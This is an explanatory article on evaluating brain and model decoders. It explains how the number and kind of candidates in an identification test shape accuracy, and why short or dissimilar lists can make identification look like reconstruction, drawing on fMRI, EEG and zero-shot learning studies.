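# Small candidate sets in decoder evaluation: identifying a target versus reconstructing it

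## What is the difference between identifying a target and reconstructing it?

A decoder is a model that predicts the content of a recorded signal from the signal itself. The signal may be a brain scan of someone looking at a photograph, or the activations of a language model, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Neuroscientists build decoders partly to learn what information an area of the brain holds, and partly because a good decoder might some day drive a prosthetic device. AI researchers want to learn what information a network holds, and they often use a probe, which is a small classifier or regressor that they train on a model's activations to predict one property, such as whether a word is a noun.

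Researchers can score a decoder on identification or on reconstruction. In identification, the decoder chooses the true target from a list of known options. In reconstruction, it has to produce the target's content without such a list.

A person in a scanner looks at a picture of a dog, a car, a face or a house. The decoder compares the scan with what it expects for each of the four pictures and outputs "dog". It is right nearly every time. The picture of the dog was in the computer before the scan began, so the scan only had to distinguish it from the other three, which takes two bits of information (a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question). Everything else about the dog, including its breed and the lawn it stands on, came from the experimenter's list, so a newspaper would be wrong to report that the computer had seen the dog in the person's head.

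That list is the candidate set, or gallery, and its wrong entries are distractors. With four candidates, blind guessing gives a chance level of 25%. A tougher comparison is the no-signal baseline, the score the same pipeline reaches when the signal is removed, shuffled between trials or replaced with noise. If the dog is the correct answer on half of the trials, a decoder that always outputs "dog" scores 50% without using the scan. A score of 50% is therefore not evidence that a decoder uses the scan, even though it is twice chance.

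Decoders that output pictures or sentences also involve a generative prior, which is what an image or text generator produces from its own training regardless of the brain signal. In *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity*, Shen, Horikawa and colleagues (2019) credit a deep generator network with adding semantically meaningful detail to the pictures they reconstructed from scans. This detail may make the pictures look much better, but some of it may not reflect brain activity at all, and that concern is greater with the diffusion models in more recent picture decoders.

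### Classification, identification, reconstruction

The cleanest definitions sit in the supplement to a paper that will come up a lot here, by Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*. Write *x* for an image, *p* for the activity pattern it evokes on a given trial, and *l(x)* for a label such as "dog". Then:

- Classification: given *p*, determine *l(x)*.
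- Identification: given *p* and a finite set of images that includes *x*, determine *x*.
- Reconstruction: given *p*, determine *x*.

Classification groups images into classes, so the decoder never has to tell one dog from another. In identification, the decoder has to pick out a particular dog photograph from a list of candidates, which may include other dogs. As Kay and colleagues note, identification could be called a special case of classification in which each image's label is its position in the list, but a class normally has many members. Reconstruction has the same goal as identification, but the decoder has no list to choose from.

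Terms differ between papers. *Natural Image Reconstruction from fMRI Based on Node–Edge Interaction and Multi–Scale Constraint* uses the same levels but calls the middle one, identification, "image recognition". When a decoder ranks the whole list of candidates instead of picking one, the task is usually called retrieval.

### Two experiments from 2008

Kay and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The two subjects, who were also co-authors, looked at 1,750 greyscale photographs. The team used the data to fit a separate model for each voxel in the early visual areas. Each model describes which part of the visual field, which edge orientations and what level of detail, coarse or fine, the voxel responds to. It can predict how active the voxel will be for any photograph, including a new one. A model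 that predicts activity from a stimulus is called an encoding model.

The two subjects then viewed 120 new photographs. The algorithm predicted the activity each photograph should evoke, then matched each measured pattern to the photograph whose prediction correlated best with it. It chose correctly for 110 of the 120 photographs (92%) in one subject and 86 (72%) in the other, where chance is 0.8%. These scores used activity averaged over 13 viewings of each photograph; with single viewings, they were 51% and 32%. When the team expanded the set to 1,000 photographs, where a correct choice provides about 10 bits of information, the better subject's score fell only from 92% to 82%.

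This was an advance on classification because the decoder had no brain data for any of the test photographs. The team also tried a shortcut, which was to find the training photograph whose brain pattern was most like the new one and then pick the candidate that most resembled that photograph. The best version of this reached 5% and 5.8% accuracy. The team acknowledged that a general visual decoder would still need a way to reconstruct the image "instead of selecting the image from a known set."

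Later the same year, in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Human Brain Activity*, Miyawaki, Uchida and colleagues (2008) reconstructed images without a list of candidates, though the images were much simpler. Their subjects looked at a 10 by 10 grid in which each square was either a flickering checkerboard or plain grey. Such a grid has 2^100 possible states, so specifying one exactly takes 100 bits. The researchers trained their decoder on just 440 random patterns.

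The team could cover 2^100 possible images with 440 training examples because they decoded small pieces of the grid instead of whole images. They divided the grid into 361 overlapping pieces (single squares, pairs, and blocks of four) and trained one small decoder per piece to predict what share of its squares was flickering. A weighted sum of these predictions gave the final picture, with weights that minimised the error on the training data. They then tested the system on five letters and five geometric shapes, such as a plus sign and a square frame, that were not in the training data. The correlation between the pictures it produced and the ones on the screen averaged 0.68 for one subject and 0.62 for the other. The method used no prior about what images tend to look like, so a letter "n" in the output could not have come from a generator.

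Despite the contrast between the two papers, every one of those local decoders is a classifier with between two and five possible outputs, so the reconstruction consists of several hundred small multiple-choice answers. It still counts as reconstruction because the pieces combine freely, and the output can be a pattern nobody had written down beforehand. However, the output is always a 10 by 10 grid, even if the image shown is a photograph of a dog.

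The 100 bits measure the information needed to specify the pattern exactly, which can be much more than the decoder recovers. Suppose a decoder gets each square right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its picture will have around 20 wrong squares, will be perfect about once in five billion attempts, and will convey about 28 bits. But if the true pattern is mixed with 999 random ones and we choose the one closest to the decoder's picture, we will be right more than 99% of the time. A decoder can therefore get a near-perfect identification score even when a fifth of the squares in its picture are wrong.

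### Reconstruction as identification from a vast set

One might object that identification and reconstruction differ only in the length of the candidate list, since a digital picture is always one of finitely many. The study by Kay and colleagues used greyscale photographs of 500 by 500 pixels, and at 256 brightness levels there are about 2^2,000,000 possible pictures in that format. If the identification algorithm were run over all of them, the result would be a reconstruction by any definition, because the list would exclude no possible picture. Only the limits of computers prevent this.

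The way Miyawaki and colleagues measured their own success supports the objection. They put the presented pattern among random ones and checked whether it was the closest match to the reconstruction. It was, far more often than chance, in lists of up to 10 million. By extrapolation, they estimated that the method would still be right 10% of the time with 10^10.8 candidates for one subject and 10^7.4 for the other. The corresponding estimates from Kay and colleagues, who claimed only identification, are 10^11.3 and 10^7.3, so the two studies did about equally well on this measure. The comparison is rough because the stimuli and the amount of scanning behind each answer differed, and Miyawaki and colleagues themselves call direct comparison difficult. Still, it would be hard to argue from these numbers that the two teams extracted different kinds of information from the brain. There are 2^100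 possible patterns, or about 10^30, so even the better subject's reconstructions fall far short of singling out one pattern among them all.

Work that followed from the same Berkeley laboratory sits squarely between the two tasks. Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity*, went back to the brain data from the 2008 identification study and set out to reconstruct the photographs. Their method rests on Bayes' theorem, which Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, lay out for this setting:

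*p*(image | activity) ∝ *p*(activity | image) × *p*(image)

(Strictly, their version is about features of the image.) The first factor on the right comes from the encoding model and measures how well an image would explain the scan. The second is the prior, which is how probable the image was before anyone looked at the scan, and it doesn't depend on the brain. With a flat prior, only the scan affects the result. The 2009 team used two encoding models, one for edges and textures in early visual areas and one for the category of the scene in areas further forward, and used a huge library of natural photographs for the prior. The procedure therefore scores the pictures in a library and returns the one with the highest score, which is mechanically very close to identification. Naselaris and colleagues report that the prior substantially affected the quality of the reconstructions.

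Two years later the laboratory did the same for film. In *Reconstructing visual experiences from brain activity evoked by natural movies*, Nishimoto, Vu and colleagues scanned people who were watching clips and again fitted encoding models. According to Labocine (2011), the team used several hours of movie trailers for training and a library of about 5,000 hours of video downloaded at random from YouTube. The program then chose the hundred most similar clips and combined them, as Physics Today's *From brain scans of people viewing movie scenes computer roughly reconstructs* (2011) explains. According to xcorr's *Decoding fMRI activity evoked by natural movies* (2011), a neuroscience blog post, the team used a hundred because a proper probability-weighted average typically rested on only two or three clips, so it didn't work too well. Averaging the top hundred gives the published videos their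 soft, ghostly look.

The library held 18 million seconds of video. If each second counts as one candidate, choosing one conveys about 24 bits, compared with 10 bits for a thousand photographs and 100 bits for the flickering grid. The study therefore chose from a smaller space than readers might expect from the word "reconstructing" in its title, although blending let it output images that were in no single clip. Popular Science's *Mind-Reading Tech Reconstructs Videos From Brain Images* (2011) described the project as "essentially pulling experiences directly from someone's brain", but it also quoted the senior author, Jack Gallant, on the YouTube library and the fact that it did not contain the films the subjects had watched.

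The objection seems right but incomplete. Choosing from four pictures and choosing from all pictures lie on a continuous scale, with no point where identification turns into something else. But the signal has to determine more of the output as the candidate set grows. With four candidates, the signal fixes two bits and the list fills in the remaining million or so. The grid of squares uses no stored picture, so if the scan carries nothing about the top left corner, that corner comes out visibly wrong.

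The difference between identification and reconstruction affects what a researcher may claim. The encoding model that Kay and colleagues used measures the strength of contrast at each place, orientation and scale, but discards its phase, which is roughly whether an edge goes from dark to light or from light to dark. A photograph and its negative, if matched for overall brightness, should therefore produce nearly the same predicted activity, and the decoder could not tell them apart. A list of 1,000 ordinary photographs contains no negatives, so the decoder can return the correct picture, with every edge the right way round, without any information about phase. The score supports the claim that the signal separates these thousand photographs, but not that it contains everything visible in the one returned.

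### Why short lists mislead

Identification scores from small candidate sets can mislead, partly because each added distractor is another chance to fail. If a decoder ranks the true picture above nine out of ten random distractors on every trial, it will identify the picture 90% of the time from two candidates, about 73% of the time from four, and almost never from a thousand, even though the information it has decoded about the picture is the same in all three tests.

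The difficulty of identification depends on how similar the candidates are as well as how many there are. Kay and colleagues tested this by replacing their encoding model with a crude one that captured only where each voxel looks and the brightness and contrast there, with no information about orientation or fineness of detail. On the list of 120 photographs, the crude model still averaged 55% correct, against about 82% for the full one. Ordinary photographs differ so much in where their bright and busy regions lie that a blurry map of those regions is often enough to identify them. The gap between the models becomes dramatic only with much longer lists. By extrapolation, accuracy falls to 10% at about 10^5 images for the crude model and about 10^9.5 for the full one. When the full model made errors, it tended to choose photographs that looked like the right one, so it would have avoided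 many of these errors on a list without lookalikes. Miyawaki and colleagues used random grids as distractors, which were easy to tell apart because any two of them differ in about half of their squares. A fairer test of whether the decoder had read a letter "n" would have included an "n" with two squares moved as a distractor.

Identification also assumes that the right answer is on the list, which is easy to forget because it is part of the formal definition. A decoder that returns the best match always returns something. If the person in the scanner sees a cat and the list has no cat, the four-way decoder will still return one of its four pictures, probably the dog, and possibly by a comfortable margin. Tests in which the answer is always present cannot reveal this problem. Nishimoto and colleagues worked without that assumption, so their program could at best get near the film. Kay and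 colleagues began their paper by hoping for a general decoder that might one day show the visual content of dreams, but nobody can make a list of pictures that is sure to include what someone will dream.

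## How does the score depend on the number and kind of candidates?

Real decoders vary more from trial to trial than one that always beats nine in ten distractors. Some recordings are clean and others are nearly useless, so the true candidate may win easily on one trial and lose badly on the next. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds or lights in noise, has a simple model of this variation.

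### One decoder, four scores

Suppose the decoder gives every candidate a score and picks the candidate with the highest. The distractors' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true candidate's score follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a mean of d′, so d′ is how many standard deviations higher the true candidate scores than a distractor, on average. All the scores are independent.

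On a trial where the true candidate scores x, any one distractor scores lower with probability Φ(x), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. A list of m candidates has m − 1 distractors, and they all score lower with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). To get the accuracy P(m), we average this over the possible values of x, weighting each by its probability density φ(x − d′):

P(m) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

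*Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals* (Green and Dai, 1991) evaluates this integral for experiments where a listener must say which of several sounds contained a signal. The same formula works for a decoder with a candidate set.

When d′ = 2, the integral simplifies to Φ(2/√2), or 92.1%, for two candidates. Numerical integration gives 67.4% for ten candidates, 32.3% for 100 and 12.0% for 1,000. The decoder and the signal are the same in all four cases, but the best distractor tends to score higher as candidates are added. The best of 99 distractors typically scores about 2.5 and the best of 999 about 3.2, while the true candidate still averages 2.

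So papers that report 92% and 12% accuracy may describe equally good decoders. Converting accuracy back to d′ puts studies with different list lengths on one scale if the model roughly fits both, but it often doesn't, as the speech data below show.

### How many bits a score can demonstrate

Picking out one of N equally likely candidates takes log2 N bits of information, so even a perfect score is evidence of at most log2 N bits about the target per trial. In a pairwise test, that is one bit, however detailed the pictures are.

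For imperfect scores, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound. Let e be the error rate, and let I be the mutual information between signal and target, which is how much the signal reduces our uncertainty about which candidate is the right one. Before the trial, that uncertainty is log2 N bits. Once we have the decoder's answer, we could remove whatever uncertainty is left in two steps. We ask whether the answer is right, which on average takes H(e) = −e·log2 e − (1 − e)·log2(1 − e) bits. If it is wrong, which happens with probability e, we still have to find the target among the other N − 1 candidates, and that takes at most log2(N − 1) bits. The signal must have supplied the rest:

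I ≥ log2 N − H(e) − e·log2(N − 1)

A common benchmark for decoding images from EEG (electrical activity recorded at the scalp) has N = 200 candidates. A score of 91.3% on this list, which is an error rate of 8.7%, demonstrates at least 7.64 − 0.43 − 0.66 = 6.55 bits. No score on the list could demonstrate more than 7.64 bits. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a simpler, slightly weaker bound that replaces H(e) with its maximum of one bit and N − 1 with N. Here it yields about 6.0 bits.

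Fano's lower bound is valid but can be very loose, because it assumes that a wrong answer leaves us with no idea which of the other candidates is right. For the decoder with d′ = 2, it gives 0.6 bits with two candidates, 1.4 with ten, 1.2 with 100 and 0.7 with 1,000. The bound for this decoder is therefore nearly as weak with 1,000 candidates as with two.

Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, sought an estimate that does not depend on the list. They proved that, under certain conditions, the accuracy of the best possible decoder approaches the same integral as above, with d′ equal to √(2I), where I is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). By that relation, d′ = 2 corresponds to 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, at every list length. This can exceed the one bit that separates two candidates because it includes all the information the signal carries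 about the stimulus, even information that would distinguish the stimulus from others not on the list.

The new estimate relies on demanding assumptions, namely that the experimenter draws the stimuli at random from a broad population, that the decoder is close to optimal, and that the stimulus and response vary along many dimensions relative to the information they share. In a simulation with 20 classes, the Fano estimate levelled off near its ceiling of log2 20, or 4.3 bits, while the new estimate stayed close to the true value and began to overshoot only at the top of the range. But in another simulation, with three dimensions, a simple conventional estimator did better. I would trust Fano's bound as a minimum and treat the new estimate as a guess about the actual amount of information.

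### Predicting the score on a longer list

A laboratory that can test only 100 candidates may want to know how its decoder would do with 10,000. In *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017) showed what such a prediction requires, without assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

For a given trial, let U be the share of all possible distractors that the true candidate would outscore. If the list holds m − 1 distractors picked independently at random, the true candidate beats all of them with probability U^(m−1). Averaging over trials gives the expected accuracy:

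P(m) = E[U^(m−1)]

A moment is the average of a power of a quantity, so the accuracy at every list length is a moment of the distribution of U across trials. That distribution doesn't depend on m. The signal detection formula is the special case U = Φ(x).

Because the pairwise score is only the average of U, two decoders with the same pairwise score can score very differently when there are more candidates. For example, decoder A might beat 90% of distractors on every trial, while decoder B beats all of them on 80% of trials and half of them on the rest. Both score 90% with two candidates. With ten, A scores 39% and B scores 80%. With 1,000, A scores close to 0% and B still scores 80%.

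To extrapolate, a researcher has to estimate the distribution of U very close to 1, where short lists provide little evidence. If the true candidate beat all 99 distractors on a trial, its U might be 0.99 or 0.99999. With 10,000 candidates, it would almost certainly lose if its U were 0.99, but would win 90% of the time if its U were 0.99999.

Kay and colleagues used the same formula to extrapolate to billions of photographs. For each trial, they smoothed the distractors' scores into a continuous curve and calculated U from it. Without smoothing, any trial the decoder got right would have U = 1 and would be predicted to stay right on a list of any length, so the prediction depends heavily on the amount of smoothing. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini instead modeled the distribution of U with a flexible curve, which they fitted to the accuracies on shorter lists.

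They tested both approaches on photographs of 1,672 people, using a face recognition network that matches each new photograph to the nearest stored one. When they predicted the accuracy for all 1,672 people from a sample of 100, the typical error was about 11 percentage points for their own method and 5 for the better version of the smoothing method. With a sample of 400, the errors fell to 5 and 2 points.

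The predictions were less accurate in a test on printed Telugu characters. From results on 20 characters, the two versions of the smoothing method predicted that a deep neural network would score 49% and 39% on 400 characters, but it scored 98.6%. The curve-fitting method predicted 96% for that network, but it predicted 88% for logistic regression, a simpler classifier that scored 71%.

This test violated the theorem's assumption that the decoder scores each candidate separately, so that adding a candidate doesn't change the other scores. A decoder that measures the distance between a predicted vector and each candidate's fixed vector meets this assumption. An ordinary neural network classifier doesn't, because it learns all its classes together, and training on more classes may improve it.

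The theorem also assumes that the short and long lists are random samples from the same population. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2016) point out in *How many faces can be recognized?*, an earlier version of the work, that prediction is impossible without some such assumption, since the classes tested so far might all be easy to separate and the new ones nearly identical. For example, a decoder's score on a dog, a car, a face and a house gives little indication of how it would do on 400 breeds of dog.

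Later methods have reduced the errors. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, trained a small neural network to estimate U from each trial's scores, and tuned it until its estimates reproduced the accuracies observed on shorter lists. In simulations that extrapolated from 100 or 500 classes to 2,000, a factor of at most 20, its median error was below 5 percentage points in almost all settings. Kay and colleagues' figure of 10^9.5 photographs is more than a million times the length of the longest list they tested, so it is better read as a way of comparing two models than as a forecast.

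### When the distractors come in groups

The formulas so far treat distractors as random draws from one pool. But many test sets contain several items from each category, such as animals, vehicles or plates of food, and a decoder that detects only the category can do very well on them.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, worked out the effect on pairwise identification after a case study in which picture decoders scored above chance on that measure despite struggling to identify the right semantic cluster. Suppose a large test set contains k categories of equal size, and the experimenter picks one distractor at random. With probability 1/k it comes from the target's own category. The decoder can't tell the two apart, so it guesses and is right half the time. With probability 1 − 1/k the distractor comes from another category, and the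 decoder is right with probability q. Altogether:

Acc = 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)·q

If the decoder never mistakes one category for another, q = 1. It then scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 75% with two categories and 98.75% with 40, but it can't tell one dog from another in either case. The higher score reflects more information, since sorting pictures into 40 categories takes 5.3 bits and sorting them into two takes one. But a reader who sees 98.75% will probably assume the decoder recovers nearly everything about the picture.

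The same reasoning extends to longer lists. Suppose we draw m pictures at random from k equally likely categories and make one of them the target. The decoder finds the right category and guesses among the pictures on the list that belong to it. If a category has n pictures on the list, the target is in it with probability n/m, and the guess is then right with probability 1/n. Each category on the list therefore adds 1/m to the accuracy, however many pictures it has. Since chance is also 1/m, the decoder's score as a multiple of chance is the average number of different categories on the list, which is k·[1 − (1 − 1/k)^m].

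The table compares this decoder, with 40 categories, to the one with d′ = 2.

| Candidates | Category-only decoder | Multiple of chance | Decoder with d′ = 2 | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.75% | 2.0 | 92.1% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 89.5% | 8.9 | 67.4% | 6.7 |
| 100 | 36.8% | 37 | 32.3% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 40 | 12.0% | 120 |

The category-only decoder does better than the other decoder on the first three lists and much worse on the last. Its multiple of chance stops rising at 40, because by then every category is on the list and more pictures only add candidates to guess among. The other decoder's multiple keeps rising because its evidence varies continuously, and on some trials the target stands out from almost all the other pictures.

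An experimenter can detect the category-only decoder much more easily by choosing distractors from the target's category. The decoder's pairwise score then drops to 50%, however many categories the test set has.

### The same speech decoder with 5 to 500 distractors

A study of Chinese speech shows how much the length of the candidate list can matter. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Text-Audio Alignment for EEG-to-Text Decoding…*, used 128-electrode EEG recordings. Four people read aloud from a Chinese translation of *The Little Prince* and from a second book (about 10.8 hours of data), and eight other people listened to those readings (about 21.6 hours). The team trained a separate decoder for each condition.

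The EEGAlign decoder rates each candidate sentence by adding two scores. One measures how well the EEG signal matches the sentence's meaning, as a language model represents it. The other measures how probable the sentence's character sequence is, given the signal. For each test recording, the team mixed the true sentence with distractors drawn at random from all the other sentences in the dataset. They ran the test with 5, 20, 50, 100 and 500 distractors.

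| Candidates | Reading aloud | Multiple of chance | Listening | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 93.2% | 5.6 | 86.3% | 5.2 |
| 21 | 89.5% | 18.8 | 69.1% | 14.5 |
| 51 | 86.0% | 43.8 | 53.9% | 27.5 |
| 101 | 82.4% | 83.2 | 41.4% | 41.8 |
| 501 | 67.5% | 338 | 16.4% | 82 |

With six candidates, the reading and listening decoders have similar accuracy, but with 501, the reading decoder is right about four times as often. This is partly because both decoders score close to the maximum on the short list, which limits how much their accuracies can differ. Five random sentences from two books will mostly differ from the true one in length, rhythm and subject, so a rough match is often enough to identify it. With 500 distractors, a rough match will usually fit some wrong sentence as well. The listening decoder already makes twice as many errors with six candidates (13.7% against 6.8%),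 but this is easy to miss when both scores are high.

The decoders also use different signals, despite their similar scores. When Zheng, Xie and colleagues ranked 200 candidates by the meaning score alone, the reading decoder got 24% right on reading data and 0.5%, exactly chance, on listening data. The team describes motor signals from articulation as crucial when people read aloud. A listener's EEG has no such signals, so the 82% for reading doesn't show how well the method would work for someone who can't speak.

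Neither set of results fits a decoder that performs equally well on every trial. If the reading decoder had the same U throughout, its 93.2% with five distractors would imply less than 0.1% with 500, but it scored 67.5%. The normal model fits better but also fails, because the d′ it implies changes with the number of candidates. Under Green and Dai's approximation, the reading scores imply a d′ of about 3.0 with six candidates and 3.5 with 501, while the listening scores imply about 2.5 and then 2.0. One plausible explanation for the reading results is that most recordings are very clear and a few are close to useless. The useless ones lower the score even on the shortest list, while the decoder usually still identifies the target from the clear ones on the longest.

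### Multiples of chance and top-k scores

Zheng, Xie and colleagues stress that the multiple of chance grows with the number of candidates in both conditions. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because the multiple is the accuracy times the number of candidates, so its maximum is 6 on a list of six and 501 on a list of 501. The multiple rises whenever accuracy falls more slowly than chance does. From 101 to 501 candidates, chance fell by a factor of five, while the listening decoder's accuracy fell from 41% to 16%, a factor of 2.5, so its multiple doubled.

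An optimal decoder's multiple of chance can never fall as the list gets longer. This follows from a 2016 proof by Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini that higher values of U are more common when a decoder makes the best possible use of the signal. The multiple is m·E[U^(m−1)], which is an average of the density of U with weights that shift towards U = 1 as m grows. A poor decoder's multiple can fall, as it does for the decoder that beats nine in ten distractors on every trial, where it peaks at 3.9 with about ten candidates and is below 0.01 with 100.

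Comparisons between studies have used similar corrections. Zheng and Benjamini mention a 2016 meta-analysis of visual decoding that measured each study's strength as accuracy minus chance, divided by chance. They note that no theory justifies this formula. It is equivalent to dividing accuracy by chance and subtracting one, so the decoder with d′ = 2 would be about 140 times as strong with 1,000 candidates as with two.

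Top-k accuracy, the share of trials on which the target is among the k highest-ranked candidates, should also be compared with chance, which is k divided by the number of candidates. With six candidates, the listening decoder's top-5 score was 100%, but random ranking would score 83%, and a top-10 score on that list is 100% by definition. The measure becomes informative on the longest list, where the true sentence was among the listening decoder's first ten choices 65% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, but came first only 16% of the time. The decoder evidently narrowed the list down a lot but usually could not pick out the true sentence.

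The character error rate, the share of characters that a system gets wrong, normally describes free transcription, but it can also depend on the number of candidates. In the reading condition it rose from 7% with six candidates to 31% with 501, though the decoder and the recordings were the same. The rate is calculated on the sentence the decoder picks from the list, so every character is right when the pick is correct.

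### What a curve over list lengths adds

When a decoder scores each candidate separately, a researcher can plot accuracy against list length from a single test with the longest list available, without new recordings or retraining. The researcher records how many distractors the target beat on each trial. Suppose the target came second out of 501 candidates. If we keep only five of the 500 distractors, chosen at random, the one that beat the target will be missing 99% of the time, so this failed trial would have a 99% chance of success on the shorter list. Averaging such probabilities over trials gives the accuracy at each shorter length.

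The slope of the curve shows how much a high score depended on the list being short. The listening decoder lost 17 points when the list grew from six candidates to 21, while the reading decoder lost fewer than four. Ranking the whole dataset of more than 4,000 sentences gives some idea of how the decoders would do with no list at all. When the team ranked the sentences by meaning score alone, the true sentence typically came about 2% of the way down for reading and 5.7% for listening, or around 80th and 230th place. These rankings leave out the character score, which the reading decoder relies on heavily, but they are still far from good enough to identify a sentence that someone might freely say.

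The ranking of two decoders can also reverse as the list of candidates grows. In the Telugu tests from 2016, a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature of the image as independent, scored 94.7% on 20 characters, and logistic regression scored 92.2%. On 400 characters, naive Bayes scored 60.1% and logistic regression 71.1%.

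## Does testing on new categories solve the problem?

Researchers often test a decoder on held-out classes, which are categories excluded from its training data. This zero-shot test addresses a weakness of testing only on the training categories. Suppose a team trains a decoder on scans of people looking at dogs, cars, faces and houses, then tests it on new scans from the same four categories. The decoder can succeed by learning a separate pattern of brain activity for each label, but those four patterns won't help it identify a teapot. A decoder that can pick the teapot out of a list of new objects must have learned some relation between brain activity and the properties of pictures that holds beyond its training categories.

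Holding out classes changes only the training data. The test list can still be short, contain items that look very different from one another, and always include the right answer.

Testing on new categories gives only partial protection even against recalled labels. ConSE, a computer vision method from 2014, recognises new classes using a classifier that can output only training classes. For a photograph of a leopard, the classifier might give 70% to "tiger" and 30% to "house cat". ConSE averages the vectors that describe those two classes, weighted by the probabilities, and chooses the new class whose vector is most similar to the result. If the new classes are leopard, pig and whale, leopard is clearly the most similar. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) reports 63.7% accuracy for ConSE on ten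 new animal classes, where chance is 10%. So a model can do well on new categories even when all it extracts from the picture is a mixture of training labels.

### Old classes as distractors

Computer vision researchers developed zero-shot learning to recognise things too rare to have many labelled photographs. One standard dataset describes each of 50 animal classes by 85 attributes, such as having stripes or hooves. A model learns to relate pictures to attributes using photographs of 40 classes, then matches photographs of the ten new classes to their descriptions. For years, almost every evaluation let the model choose only among the new classes. Chao and colleagues objected that this assumes someone already knows the photograph shows a new class. In practice, the old classes are usually more common, so a useful system has to consider both old and new classes.

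In generalised zero-shot learning, a model can choose any class, old or new. One test used models trained in the usual way and changed only the candidate list to include both. The best model, a version of a method called SynC, fell from 73.4% to 0.4% accuracy on photographs of new animals, below the new chance level of 2%. On a dataset with 150 old and 50 new bird species, its accuracy fell from 54.4% to 13.2%. ConSE fell from 63.7% to 9.5% on the animals. Accuracy on photographs of old classes barely changed.

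The longer list explains only a small part of this. Going from 10 candidates to 50 would reduce a score of 73% to a little under 50% if the extra candidates were ordinary independent distractors. The old classes were much stronger competitors because the models had learned to recognise them from labelled examples. A model's "tiger" score had been trained on tigers and the other old animals but never on a leopard, so training had not lowered it for leopards.

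Chao and colleagues proposed subtracting a constant γ from the score of every old class:

chosen class = the class *c* with the highest value of *score(c)* − γ·[*c* is an old class]

The bracket equals 1 for old classes and 0 for new ones. With γ = 0, the model uses its raw scores. As the penalty γ grows without limit, the old classes are ruled out, which gives the conventional zero-shot test. Chao and colleagues varied γ, plotted accuracy on new classes against accuracy on old ones, and used the area under the curve as an overall score. The curve also helps readers avoid the opposite mistake of concluding from 0.4% that the model had learned nothing about new animals. The model could distinguish the new animals from one another quite well but could not recognize that they were new.

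Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, found the same pattern across ten methods. Accuracy on new animals fell from 59.9% to 16.8% for ALE and from 44.1% to 0.0% for DAP, an older method. Accuracy on new birds fell from 55.6% to 11.5% for SynC. Xian and colleagues recommended reporting the harmonic mean of the accuracies on old and new classes, which is low if either accuracy is low.

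They also found that some "new" classes had already been used in training. Most methods used features from an image network already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Six of the ten animal test classes, including the leopard and the giant panda, were among those 1,000. When Xian and colleagues chose test classes that the network had never trained on, ALE's score on the conventional test dropped from 78.6% to 59.9%. The replacement animals may also have been harder to tell apart, so the overlap may not explain the whole drop. But ALE's score hardly changed on the bird test, where only one of the 50 original test classes had overlapped with ImageNet.

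An extended version of the study, *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), adds evidence from ImageNet's roughly 20,000 remaining classes. SynC scored 15.8% on the 500 classes with the most photographs and 10.8% on the top 1,000, but only 5.8% on the 500 with the fewest, which tend to be more narrowly defined. *Zero-Shot Learning* concludes that the type of class in the test matters more than the number of classes.

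### A benchmark with 200 new concepts

The 200-candidate EEG benchmark mentioned earlier, THINGS-EEG2, is a zero-shot test of this kind. It contains recordings from ten people who watched rapid streams of photographs, each shown for a tenth of a second and followed by an equally long blank. The training set has 1,654 object concepts with ten photographs each, and every person saw each photograph four times. The test set has 200 other concepts with one photograph each, and every person saw each photograph 80 times. Researchers usually average each person's 80 responses to a photograph into one recording. If the noise is independent between viewings, averaging reduces it by a factor of about nine.

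In most decoders for this benchmark, one network turns the recording into a vector, and an existing vision model trained on photographs turns each candidate image into a vector. The decoder ranks the 200 test images by how similar their vectors are to the recording's. A random ranking would put the correct image first 0.5% of the time.

Training itself is a form of identification. In a batch of recordings and their matching images, let *s*ᵢⱼ be the scaled similarity between recording *i* and image *j*. The loss for recording *i* is

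−log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) ]

The training loss falls as the network scores the true image higher relative to the others in the batch, which often number about a thousand. This rewards the network for recovering whatever distinguishes one photograph from the rest, so it need not recover anything that most photographs share.

The table gives the share of trials on which the decoder's first choice was correct. The top row shows a 2023 decoder by Du and colleagues, using figures from *Neuroscience-inspired Staged Representation Learning with Disentangled Coarse- and Fine-Grained Semantics* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Jiang, She and colleagues (2026) built SAMGA, the last decoder in the table, and report the other figures in *Subject-Aware Multi-Granularity Alignment for Zero-Shot EEG-to-Image Retrieval*.

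| Decoder | Trained on the same person | Tested on a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (2023) | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| NICE (2024) | 16.1% | 6.2% |
| ATM (2024) | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| UBP (2025) | 50.9% | 12.4% |
| NeuroBridge (2026) | 63.2% | 19.0% |
| Shallow Alignment (2026) | 82.6% | 22.4% |
| SAMGA (April 2026) | 91.3% | 34.4% |

Decoders score much lower on people whose recordings were not in the training data, because heads, electrode positions and brain responses differ from person to person. The decoder places a new person's recordings in somewhat the wrong part of the vector space. Yadav, Lotey and colleagues reached 35.3% on new people in *Structured Visual Target Learning for Cross-Subject EEG-to-Image Retrieval* (September 2026).

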